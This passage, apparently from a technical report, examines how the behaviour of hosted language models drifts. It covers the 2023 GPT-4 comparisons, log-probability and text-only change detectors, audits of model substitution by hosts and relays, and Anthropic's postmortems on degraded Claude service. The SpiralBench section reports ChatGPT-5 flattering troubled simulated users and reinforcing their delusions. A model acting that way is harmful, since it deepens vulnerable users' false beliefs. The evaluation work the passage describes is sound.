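A smaller test shows that a minor change in output can make a score collapse. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 the abstracts of 200 scientific papers and asked for a yes or no in square brackets. The share of answers that passed fell from 99.5% in March to 0.5% in June. The June version still put its answer in brackets, but it capitalized "Yes".

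Random variation cannot account for all these differences. On 1,506 opinion-survey questions, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between March and June. When Chen and colleagues ran each version twice, 2.8% of the March version's answers and 7.0% of the June version's differed between runs. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls these reruns the closest published counterpart to his null test, which compares a model with itself to measure noise.

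### Loss of capability and change of behaviour

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability, which is what it can do, from its behaviour, which is what it does in response to a particular prompt. In their account, a model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, which takes months and which the developer never repeats for a given model. Fine-tuning, a cheaper round of training that follows, shapes the model's behaviour and can bring out or suppress a capability. Because providers fine-tune regularly, Narayanan and Kapoor expect behaviour to vary much more than capability.

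In slides from October, after the expanded edition had come out, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) still saw no evidence of lost capability and argued that slightly different prompts would elicit it. The data support them on primes and code. Their case is weaker on happy numbers, where the March version did well and Chen and colleagues report no prompt that restored the June version to that level. The June version might have counted correctly if made to write out the steps, but the experiment does not show this.

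A team can check whether a capability was lost by rerunning the failed cases with a reworded prompt, or by removing formatting before the judge scores them. If the passes return, the capability is still there. If they don't, it may be lost, but an untried prompt might still work. It also helps to record for each case, as in the programming table, whether the unedited output works in the product and whether its content is correct.

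A change in how GPT-4 formats its code can hurt users as much as a change in the code's quality. A program that sends the code straight to a Python interpreter fails if the code is wrapped in formatting marks, and it also fails if the logic is wrong. The program's developers can fix the first problem by stripping the marks or changing the prompt. To fix the second, they may have to go back to the older snapshot, if the provider still offers it, or choose another model.

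The same update can break one application and repair another. Chen and colleagues tested an agent that searches Wikipedia to answer questions and requires the model's output to be in a fixed format. The agent gave the expected answer to 1.2% of the questions with the March version of GPT-4 and 37.8% with the June version. In one example, the March version correctly identified two politicians as Democrats, but the agent could not read its output and returned an error message.

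Developers therefore had reason to complain even if GPT-4 had not become less capable. In his blog post *20th July 2023*, Willison (2023) doubted that the model was declining and thought that users were noticing more of its flaws as the novelty wore off. He objected to the lack of release notes, because developers cannot build dependable software on a platform that changes in "completely undocumented and mysterious ways".

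### ChatGPT-5 in August and October 2025

Two years later, a retest under an alias found that ChatGPT-5's responses to troubled users had reversed. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) used 14 of the 30 opening messages from SpiralBench, a benchmark of long conversations about conspiracy theories, mania and similar subjects. One message describes elevators that stop at whichever floor the user is thinking of. Another model, Kimi K2, plays a trusting user for 20 turns.

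Graders look for four harmful behaviours in each reply (flattery, escalation, reinforcement of delusions and harmful advice) and four helpful ones (pushback, calming, changing the subject and referral to outside help). They rate each instance from 1 to 3, and the score is the average total per turn.

Both runs called `gpt-5-chat-latest`, which OpenAI says points to the GPT-5 snapshot currently used in ChatGPT. In August 2025, shortly after GPT-5's launch, harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour by about ten to one. In early October, helpful behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour by a margin of the same order of magnitude.

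Kaplan's summary attributes both runs to Kirgis and colleagues, but the August results came from SpiralBench itself, whose creator co-wrote the paper. Some of the difference could therefore come from how the two runs were set up or graded. However, ChatGPT-4o, which was also tested in both months, scored roughly the same each time. A general change in the harness or the judge should have moved its scores as well, so this is less likely to be the main cause.

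GPT-5 graded the conversations in this comparison. Two research assistants also graded each October conversation. They too found more helpful behaviour than harmful, but at a ratio of only about 2.6 to one (5.05 against 1.95). The sample is small, since the 280 replies in each run come from 14 conversations.

The retest shows that the service's behavior drifted while its name stayed the same, and that the change was an improvement. It cannot show what OpenAI changed. Kirgis and colleagues list several reasons why two services built on the same model can behave differently, including further training, system prompts and safety filters. Any of these could have changed between August and October. Establishing that the model itself had changed would require a more direct method.

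Kirgis and colleagues conclude that much safety testing is "practically for naught", because behaviour can change overnight while the model and version remain the same. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because the model name was an alias and the version behind it may well have changed. The result is a good reason to date every test of an alias and repeat it often, but it is much weaker evidence about how stable a fixed snapshot is.

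They also compared each alias with the ChatGPT website, where research assistants pasted in the simulated user's messages by hand. For ChatGPT-4o, harmful behaviour scored 12.70 through the developer interface and 7.40 on the website. The two scores were much closer for ChatGPT-5, at 1.95 and 2.26. A team that wants to know how a chat product behaves for its users therefore has to test that product, even when the provider offers developers an alias for the same model.

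Kaplan observes that neither study states how small a change it could have detected. This hardly matters for a tenfold reversal, but it does for some of the 2023 results. On questions from the United States medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.1%, while 12.2% of its answers changed. A reader cannot tell how many of those changes came from the update without knowing how often the March version gave different answers when asked the same question again.

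## Hourly monitoring of 189 endpoints: detecting a provider's change

A team can look for a change on the provider's side without running its own suite. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, and some providers return the highest of these probabilities on request. A change to the model or the serving stack usually shifts them, even when the output text stays the same. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) used these probabilities to monitor 189 endpoints (each one model on one provider's servers) every hour for more than four months.

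Cost had been the main obstacle to such monitoring. An earlier project, DailyBench, ran a benchmark on five models four times a day and shut down after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. The new method needs only a one-letter prompt and a single token of output.

### Turning log probabilities into a test

Providers report each probability as a natural logarithm, so 50% becomes −0.69 and 5% becomes −3.00. These log probabilities vary slightly between identical requests because of the same rounding effects that change answers at temperature 0. Chauvin and colleagues therefore compare averages, since one different value doesn't prove that the provider changed anything.

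Each request contains only the letter "x" and asks for one token. Providers return the token with the log probabilities of the most likely candidates, 5 to 20 depending on the provider. The prompt can be unrelated to users' tasks because fine-tuning and compression typically alter all of a model's weights, which shifts the probabilities after almost any prompt. Of the 16 prompts the researchers tried, the longest, at 33 tokens, detected changes only about one percentage point better than "x".

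Suppose a team sends "x" four times on Monday and four times on Tuesday, and the provider returns log probabilities for two tokens, "Hello" and "It":

| Request | "Hello", Monday | "It", Monday | "Hello", Tuesday | "It", Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50 | −1.20 | −0.58 | −1.00 |
| 2 | −0.52 | −1.18 | −0.60 | −1.02 |
| 3 | −0.48 | −1.22 | −0.62 | −0.98 |
| 4 | −0.50 | −1.20 | −0.60 | −1.00 |
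| Average | −0.50 | −1.20 | −0.60 | −1.00 |

The average for "Hello" moved by 0.10 and the average for "It" by 0.20. The test statistic *S* is the mean of these distances, here 0.15. For *n* tokens it is

*S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*āᵢ* − *b̄ᵢ*|,

where *āᵢ* and *b̄ᵢ* are the average log probabilities of token *i* in the two periods. If a token drops off the list of top candidates in one response, the researchers give it the lowest value on that list, since its true value cannot be higher.

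A permutation test then shows whether chance could produce so large a distance. If nothing changed overnight, the labels "Monday" and "Tuesday" are arbitrary, and any other division of the eight responses into two groups of four should give a similar *S*. There are 70 ways to assign the labels. Only the real assignment and the one with the two labels swapped reach 0.15, because exchanging even one Monday response for a Tuesday one roughly halves the distance. The *p*-value is therefore 2/70, or about 0.03. With ten responses from each period there are 184,756 assignments, so a program usually tries a random sample of them.

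### Sensitivity and cost on known changes

To measure how small a change the test can detect, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. They took five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and made 58 variants of each. They trained some variants for 1 to 512 extra steps, using one conversation per step. They made others by deleting about a thousandth or more of the weights, or by adding random noise to the weights.

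They compared their method with two others. One compares the model's accuracy on each of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. The other, Model Equality Testing, compares 50-token passages. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a changed model produces a larger test statistic than an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
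|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The intervals for the first two methods overlap, so the overall figures are weak evidence that log probabilities are more sensitive than the algebra questions. The gap is clearer for small changes. Log probability tracking reached an AUC of 0.9 when the researchers had deleted only about 0.1% of a model's weights. To reach the same AUC, they had to delete about 6% of the weights for the algebra questions and half for Model Equality Testing. All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. On the smallest model, one LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning.

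The methods clearly differ in cost, but the paper's token counts show that the yearly figures, including the $0.14, cover only one round of prompts per hour at GPT-4.1's prices. Each test in the benchmark used ten rounds from each version, so an hourly monitor has to pool responses over many hours to run a complete test. Sending ten new rounds every hour would cost ten times as much with any of the methods.

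### 37 suspected changes

Many providers do not return log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues sent a request to all 813 endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers. Of the 710 that responded, 164 (23%) returned log probabilities. Access can also disappear. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own interface.

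In the field study, a program compared each endpoint's latest 24 hourly responses with the 24 before them. It reported a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An *S* of 1.0 means the probability of a typical token has changed by a factor of about 2.7, nearly seven times the shift in the Monday and Tuesday example. The rule prevents many false alarms but loses much of the sensitivity the method showed on TinyChange.

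The program reported 37 changes on 29 endpoints. In the table, ten endpoints each watched for a tenth of a year together count as one endpoint-year.

| Provider | Changes | Endpoints | Endpoint-years | Changes per endpoint-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 11 | 71 | 13.0 | 0.8 |
| Fireworks | 9 | 14 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Nebius | 7 | 36 | 8.2 | 0.9 |
| Lambda | 6 | 18 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
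| xAI | 1 | 14 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| All | 37 | 189 | 42.8 | 0.86 |

Most of these counts are too small to rank the providers. OpenAI has the best record in the table, with no changes in 6.9 endpoint-years, but its true rate could still be as high as about 0.4 a year. Two of the 37 changes also appeared on a paid endpoint for the same model, so the number of separate events is closer to 35.

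Chauvin and colleagues stress that 34 of the 37 changes affected open-weight models, where users might expect more stability. That share is less striking given that about four-fifths of the endpoints belonged to companies that mainly serve such models.

No provider confirmed any of the changes. In June and July 2025, the researchers asked four companies about the changes they had suspected so far. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation, nobody can calculate how many of the 37 detections were false alarms or how many real changes the rule missed. Shifts this large and sudden are unlikely to be random noise, but some may have been harmless. On one Chutes endpoint, the names of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which probably reflects a superficial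 change to the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

### Comparing a host with the published weights

Monitoring an endpoint over time cannot detect a fault that was present from the first day. For open-weight models, an auditor can check for such a fault by running the published weights and comparing the results with the host's output. Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed a test for this in *Model Equality Testing* (2024) that needs only the output text.

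The auditor gives the same prompts to the host and to a trusted copy of the model, about ten times each, and lines up the completions character by character. The test compares how often two texts agree at the same position. Suppose that two texts from the trusted copy agree at 30% of positions on average, and so do two texts from the host, but a text from one and a text from the other agree at only 20%. The statistic is 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.20 = 0.20. If both sources produced the same mix of texts, all three averages would be equal and the statistic would be close to zero. In simulations, the test detected compressed and watermarked models with a median power of 77.4%. (A watermark is a hidden pattern in the choice of words that identifies the text as machine-made.)

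In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 endpoints at nine companies that served Meta's Llama models. They flagged an endpoint only if its output differed from that of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit weights. They flagged eleven: all four at Perplexity, three of four at Amazon Bedrock, two at Groq, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. The output of Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from the published model's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Each audit cost less than a dollar. All of the endpoints at Together AI passed; the paper discloses that Liang, a co-author, co-founded that company. The team did not share the results with any audited provider before publication.

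These results are two years old and are weak evidence about the same companies today. A more lasting finding from Gao and colleagues is that, on a set of programming problems, the distance between two endpoints' outputs correlated only moderately with the difference in their accuracy (*R*² = 0.392). Some pairs had very different outputs but similar accuracy, often because both endpoints were almost always wrong in different ways.

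### Methods that need only the text

Two teams have since found ways to detect changes cheaply on endpoints that do not return log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts for which the two most likely next tokens are almost equally probable. At temperature 0, rounding noise makes the model alternate between the two, and even a tiny change to the weights can make it favour one of them.

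To find such prompts, a program sends short random prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It then records 50 answers to each of five such prompts as a reference. Every later check takes three answers per prompt. If an unchanged model picks two tokens equally often, three answers to one prompt will agree by chance a quarter of the time, and all five prompts will do so in about one check in a thousand. On an enlarged TinyChange, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year, while Model Equality Testing reached 0.88 for $67.

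Chauvin and colleagues found usable prompts on 78% of 131 inexpensive endpoints. The method failed on two endpoints whose provider hid the model's reasoning, because the first visible token comes after a long hidden text. In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One of these has a public explanation. According to its changelog, Together AI began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, on 29 January 2026. This confirms that the method can detect a replacement on a live service, though the change is much larger than those in TinyChange.

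The second method checks whether a reseller has swapped an expensive model for a cheap one. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ask a model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in which options they pick most often, so the answer frequencies serve as a fingerprint. The researchers compare the reseller's frequencies with those from the official service, compute a *p*-value for each of five questions and combine the results. An audit takes 250 requests, which cost between $0.003 and $0.048 on the four models they priced. They report high detection rates across 240 pairings of a claimed model with a substitute, some of which involve closed models such as Claude Sonnet 5.5.

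Their test can also raise an alarm when the model is genuine. If the reseller adds its own system prompt or overrides the settings, the frequencies can shift by an amount that varies by model. Miao and colleagues conclude that the test alone cannot distinguish a substitute model from added tools, retrieval or other changes in the serving stack.

### Kimi K2 on different hosts

A suite of realistic tasks reveals more about the kind of fault. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, publishes such a suite for companies that host its open weights. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* explains that the program sends a host a fixed set of conversations with tools available. It then compares the host's tool calls, and the reason each response ended, with those from Moonshot's own service.

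vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes what happened when an engineer ran the suite on Kimi K2 in vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program. On Moonshot's service, 4,000 requests had produced 1,286 tool calls, all of them valid. The engineer's first run produced 218 valid calls. The cause was not in the weights. He found three faults in the software around them:

- vLLM left out the marker that tells the model to begin its turn, so the model often continued the user's text instead of replying.
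- When an earlier message in the conversation was empty, the software inserted a stray fragment of code into the prompt.
- The parser, which extracts tool calls from the model's output, discarded calls whose identifiers deviated slightly from the official format.

After repairs, the number of valid calls rose to 1,007 according to the post's table, or 971 according to its text. Another 318 were still invalid. Many were for tools that the current conversation did not offer. Moonshot's service prevents this with an extra component that restricts the model to the tools on offer, and vLLM had no equivalent.

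The one-letter prompt "x" might have exposed the first of these faults, but not the other two, which arise only in conversations with tools. Other faults appear only in long outputs. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, which accompanied Kimi K2.6, therefore adds competition mathematics as a stress test for compression damage and cache bugs that short benchmarks miss. It also adds a check that the host enforces the right sampling settings, because wrong settings explained many of the low scores users had reported. The full set takes about 15 hours on two eight-GPU servers. Moonshot sells the service it uses as the standard, so it has a commercial interest in showing that rivals fall short. However, the invalid calls in the vLLM case are errors regardless of which service is the standard.

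### Reading an alarm together with the pass rate

A team needs results from both a change detector, which shows whether an endpoint has changed, and an evaluation suite, which shows whether its performance has fallen. The table below counts a fall only if it is larger than noise, for instance by McNemar's test.

| | Pass rate fell | Pass rate did not fall |
|---|---|---|
| **Change detected** | A change by the provider is a leading suspect. Rerun the cases on another snapshot or host. | Something changed, but the suite shows no loss. Record the date and run the other important suites. |
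| **No change detected** | Check the harness, environment, judge and mix of cases first. A small or partial change by the provider remains possible. | Neither test gives a reason to act. A loss outside the suite's coverage is still possible. |

An endpoint changes 0.86 times a year on average, so it has only about a 1.6% chance of changing in any given week. If the alarm and the fall in evaluation scores come in the same week, coincidence is therefore unlikely, provided that the team changed nothing of its own that week. If the team also edited a prompt, either change could have caused the fall, and the team would need to test them separately.

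Alarms are common even when the suite's score has not fallen, and they are often harmless. Compressing a model can change the results of many test cases without lowering accuracy, as in Amazon's tests, and a sensitive detector would flag that change. Improvements also raise alarms. But the suite may be missing a real drop in quality, especially if it is small or covers only part of what the product does.

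A fall in scores without an alarm suggests that the cause is on the team's own side, but the strength of that evidence depends on the detector. An alarm rule as strict as the one in the field study misses moderate changes. A fault that affects one request in ten moves the average log probability only a tenth as far as a complete change, so the detector could miss a routing error like Anthropic's in 2025. A provider could also recognise the monitoring prompt and answer it from stored responses, although Chauvin and colleagues think this would risk its reputation. The detector must also call the same endpoint as the product, because an unchanged model at one host is no evidence that the model is unchanged at another.

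### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

The providers' terms determine which of these comparisons a team can still make. Anthropic tells customers that if they notice a difference under a stable model name, an infrastructure update is "the most likely cause", because a snapshot's weights stay fixed. That may be right once a team has ruled out chance and its own changes, but it is a poor first assumption.

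OpenAI's model names that can point to updated versions give less protection than fixed snapshots. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and its API on 28 May 2026 without renaming it. Switching between fixed snapshots is also risky. An older copy of OpenAI's API reference, hosted by Apidog, classes changes in how models respond to prompts between snapshots as "backwards-compatible", so a new snapshot can break a customer's prompt without counting as a breaking change.

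Even a fixed snapshot does not last. OpenAI's *Deprecations* and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* give these minimum notice periods before a model closes:

| Type of model | Minimum notice |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, generally available | 6 months |
| OpenAI, specialised variants such as `gpt-5.1-chat-latest` | 3 months |
| OpenAI, previews | Much shorter, such as 2 weeks |
| Anthropic, publicly released | 60 days |

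OpenAI can shorten its notice periods for safety or compliance reasons. Anthropic warns that its models may have different retirement dates on cloud platforms. Once Anthropic retires a model, requests to it fail, so a product that still uses the old name stops working instead of silently switching to a new model.

Once a model is retired, old comparisons that used it also can't be repeated. OpenAI shut down the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 on 26 March 2026 and will shut down the June 2023 one on 23 October. It has also shut down `gpt-5-chat-latest`, the alias whose behaviour reversed in 2025. Its Evals platform, where customers could store and run their suites, becomes read-only on 31 October 2026 and closes on 30 November. Moving a suite from there to another tool may change the harness or the judge, so a team should first run the same model in both places.

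The notice period is the last chance to compare the old model with its replacement under the same conditions. A team should run both on the same cases within a few days of each other, repeat the runs to measure noise, and keep the old model's outputs. If the team later changes the judge, it will need those outputs to regrade, because it can't generate new ones after the old model is retired.

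## Two periods of degraded Claude service, 2025 and 2026

Anthropic has twice confirmed, after weeks of complaints, that its own changes had made Claude worse. The faults were in the serving stack in August and September 2025, and in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in March and April 2026. Anthropic explained each episode in a postmortem, an engineering report on what went wrong. Both explanations come from the company itself, which has a commercial interest in showing that it did not lower quality on purpose to save money. Users could see the symptoms but not the servers or the internal test results.

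### Three faults in the serving stack in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that overlapped in late August. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon Trainium, Nvidia GPU and Google TPU chips, and offers it through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI.

The earliest fault was in the router, which assigns each request to a server. On 5 August it began sending some short Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for a context window (the text a model can take in at once) of a million tokens. Short requests got worse answers on these servers, though Anthropic does not explain why. At first the error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across servers raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August.

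The routing was also "sticky", so a follow-up message usually went to the same wrong server, and some users got repeated poor answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in the period had at least one misrouted message. A fault that affects a small share of requests can reach many users because each user sends many requests. With 50 independent requests and a 0.8% risk on each, the chance of at least one error is 33%. On Bedrock, the misrouted share peaked at only 0.18%.

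The output corruption began on 25 August, when Anthropic misconfigured its TPU servers. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context. An answer to an English question might have a Thai word in the middle, and code could contain obvious syntax errors. The fault lasted until 28 August on Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 and until 2 September on Sonnet 4.

The history of the token-selection fault goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic found that its TPU sampling code sometimes lost the most probable token at temperature 0. The sampling code narrows the choice of next token to the most probable candidates before the model picks one. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so they could rank different tokens first, and engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025 (the postmortem gives both the 25th and the 26th), they released a proper fix for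 the precision problem and removed the workaround.

The workaround had also been hiding a second bug. The code used an approximate search to find the top candidates quickly, and for certain batch sizes and model configurations this search returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the bug came and went depending on whether engineers had debugging tools on. Anthropic has since moved to an exact search, which is slightly slower.

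Anthropic confirmed the token-selection fault on Haiku 3.5 and suspected it on two other models. Its status notice *Model output quality* (2025) listed Sonnet 4 among the affected models on 9 September, but by 17 September the company had failed to reproduce the fault on that model.

### Why the faults looked like random variation

The faults differed in their symptoms, the models they affected and their dates. A customer using Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's API could encounter both the routing error and the corruption in the same week, while a customer on Bedrock could encounter only the routing error, and rarely. Users' accounts would therefore often have conflicted. At first, Anthropic could not distinguish the reports from the usual variation in user feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

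The company's evaluations missed the faults as well. A fault that touches few requests barely moves a pass rate, just as it barely moves an average log probability. Anthropic has not published how much worse the misrouted answers were, so suppose that misrouting made a case 20 points less likely to pass, and that 5% of cases flip between runs:

| Where the test requests go | Share misrouted | Fall in pass rate | Cases needed to detect it reliably |
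|---|---|---|---|
| Live router, early August | 0.8% | 0.16 points | about 150,000 |
| Live router, worst hour | 16% | 3.2 points | about 380 |
| Straight to a long-context server | 100% | 20 points | about 50 |

(The last row assumes that 25% of cases flip, since a 20-point fall requires at least 20%.) Anthropic, unlike its customers, can choose which server handles a request. It could have tested each group of servers separately, which would have been far more efficient than adding cases to a general suite.

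Anthropic says the degradation was also hard to detect partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it can still pass a long task. It adds that engineers relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and that privacy rules limited their access to users' conversations, especially unreported ones, which made the failures harder to study. Anthropic already released changes to a small "canary" group before everyone else, but this helps only if someone can measure the harm within that group.

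### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, again describes three overlapping causes, this time in the product around the model. They affected Claude Code, the Claude Agent SDK (a kit for building agents) and Claude Cowork. Anthropic says they did not affect its API or its inference layer, the part of the serving stack that runs the model.

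On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort setting, which governs how long the model reasons before it acts, from high to medium. It did so because some users waited so long that the program appeared to have frozen. Internal tests had shown that medium effort gave "slightly lower intelligence" and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people stayed on the default, and on 7 April the company reversed the change. In this case the evaluations had detected the loss, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind it.

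The bug of 26 March concerned Claude's record of its own reasoning. With every new request, Claude Code sends the conversation so far, including the reasoning behind earlier edits. A cache saves Claude from reprocessing earlier text, but it expires when a session sits idle, so Claude has to process the whole conversation again at the next request. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team gave the extreme example of a 900,000-token session, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). To reduce this processing, Anthropic decided to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour.

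A coding error repeated the deletion on every later turn. Each request kept only the latest block of reasoning, so Claude still had a record of its actions but less and less of the reasoning behind them. It repeated itself, forgot things and made odd tool choices. The repeated deletions also kept later requests from using the cache, and Anthropic thinks this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

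Human and automated code reviews, unit tests, full test runs and employees' own use of the product all missed the bug. It occurred only in sessions that had sat idle for an hour. An ordinary suite never creates such a session, however many cases it has, because it runs its tasks straight through. An unrelated internal experiment also made the bug harder to reproduce, and a change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

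On 16 April, alongside Opus 4.7, Anthropic added a system prompt instruction to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and final answers to 100 words or fewer unless the task required more. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no regression. A broader set of evaluations then found a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

If Anthropic's account is right, the effect of these faults depended on who controlled the harness. A team that called the model through the API with its own harness would have seen no change. But a team that built its product on the Agent SDK could have seen its pass rate fall although neither the model nor its own code had changed. A detector that monitors the model's token probabilities through the API would have found nothing. Teams that build on the SDK therefore need to record the SDK version and effort setting with each result, as well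 as the model name.

### Removing prompt lines one at a time

Anthropic found the harm from the length limit by ablation, which means removing one part of a system to see what it contributes. The team runs a suite with the full prompt, then reruns it for each line with only that line removed. If removing a line raises the pass rate by three points, the line was lowering it by that much.

If 10% of cases flip, a suite needs about 870 cases to detect a three-point change reliably. For a 40-line prompt, a Bonferroni correction for 40 tests raises this to about 1,840, and testing every line takes some 75,000 runs for each model. Screening all the lines on a smaller suite and then retesting the few suspicious ones on fresh cases takes fewer runs.

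Deleting one line at a time can also miss harm that lines cause together. If two lines both ask for short answers, deleting either one leaves the answers short, so each line looks harmless even if the pair does damage. Testing every pair among 40 lines would take 780 comparisons, so a team would do better to test related lines as a group. Anthropic says the length limit did harm "in combination with other prompt changes".

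The 3% result is hard for outsiders to judge because Anthropic does not name the evaluation, give its size or say whether the figure means percentage points. Only one evaluation in the broader set showed the drop, and with so many tests, one could show a drop by chance. Chance is less likely, though, because the same drop appeared on both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Removing the line was an easy precaution that required less proof than a published finding would.

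### The remedies and their record

The six faults called for different tests. The last column below is an inference from Anthropic's descriptions.

| Fault | In service | A test that could have shown it |
|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August to 4 September 2025, when the fix began | Cases sent to each group of servers, or continuously through the live router |
| Output corruption | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | A search for out-of-place characters and broken code |
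| Token selection | Late August to 4 September 2025 on Haiku 3.5 | Runs on the live TPU servers at many batch sizes |
| Lower effort | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Internal tests did show a small loss |
| Lost reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | A session in the public build, resumed after an hour |
| Length limit | 16 to 20 April 2026 | A broader suite, run with and without the line |

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, ones that better separate a working implementation from a broken one. More sensitive evaluations need far fewer cases to detect a fault. If a case loses 80 points on a faulty server instead of 20, detecting the early routing error takes about 10,000 cases instead of 150,000. The company also added a check for unexpected characters to its release process. This check suits rare, unmistakable errors because one Thai word in an English answer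 can trigger it even if the average score doesn't change.

The other main promise was to run quality evaluations continuously on the production systems. Tests before release run on servers and settings that engineers chose, while continuous production tests go through the live router to the same chips that serve customers, so they can also catch faults that begin after release. These tests have to run at all hours, because the share of misrouted requests changed from hour to hour. Their results also have to be kept separate for each platform and server group, or the average will again hide a local fault.

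Anthropic's remedies of April 2026 concern changes to the product. The company said it would run a broad evaluation suite on each model whenever it changed Claude Code's system prompt, and continue the ablations. Testing each model separately makes sense because the length limit, written for Opus 4.7, also harmed Opus 4.6. Changes that might lower intelligence would get a trial period and a gradual release. More employees would use the exact public build, where internal experiments could not mask a bug.

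The 2025 remedies have a mixed record. Anthropic said in 2026 that it could "immediately confirm" that the API and inference layer were sound. Continuous production tests should make this possible, though Anthropic did not say how it had confirmed it. But its evaluations did not at first reproduce the new problems, and users again alerted the company to them. The remedies targeted the serving stack, so they may have worked as intended and still missed faults in Claude Code.

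There is little public evidence on the period since April 2026. Neither postmortem gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate for the new tests. InfoQ reports that a Reddit user still found brevity instructions in the system prompt after Anthropic announced their removal. However, the user complained about the words "short and concise", which are not in the sentence Anthropic says it removed, so both accounts could be true.

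The company's status page is not a good measure either, because a count of its "degraded performance" notices would mix outages with losses of quality. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), a notice of 27 November, concerns requests that returned errors, not worse answers.

### One user's logs

Users noticed both declines before Anthropic's tests detected them, and the company credits specific, reproducible reports with helping it find the causes. Relations with users were tense in 2026. Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers* reports that Cherny attributed the changes users noticed mainly to product choices, and Fortune (2026) reported that some users felt "gaslit" by the company's response. An outside engineer quoted by LeadDev pointed out that about seven weeks passed between the first change and the postmortem.

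The best-known complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chipmaker AMD, who published an audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files with 234,760 tool calls between 30 January and 1 April 2026. The GitHub user benvanik (2026) gives the full text in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* and explains that Claude produced it from "my extensive data", so it appears to describe one heavy user's work on four projects. According to TechRadar, Laurenzo wrote that every senior engineer on her team had reported similar experiences.

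The audit counts what the agent did, so it doesn't depend only on anyone's impression of quality:

| | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files it had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

An agent that edits files without reading them is more likely to break the surrounding code. These changes are large and consistent with a model that reasons less. A team can also compute this measure from ordinary logs, without test cases or a judge.

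The timing fits Anthropic's account less well. Most of the fall in reading came in mid-February, and the estimated length of Claude's reasoning had dropped by two-thirds before the end of the month, but the first change Anthropic named came on 4 March. Either something else changed in February or the comparison is flawed. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code that month, which could account for some of the difference.

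The user's work changed too. In February they ran one to three sessions at a time, and in early March five to ten or more, across ten projects. Based on the percentages in the table, there were about 1,200 edits in the first period and 15,000 in the last. Most of the January logs were lost. Even within the supposedly good period, files read per edit fell from 21.8 one week to 6.3 the next, so the baseline was not steady.

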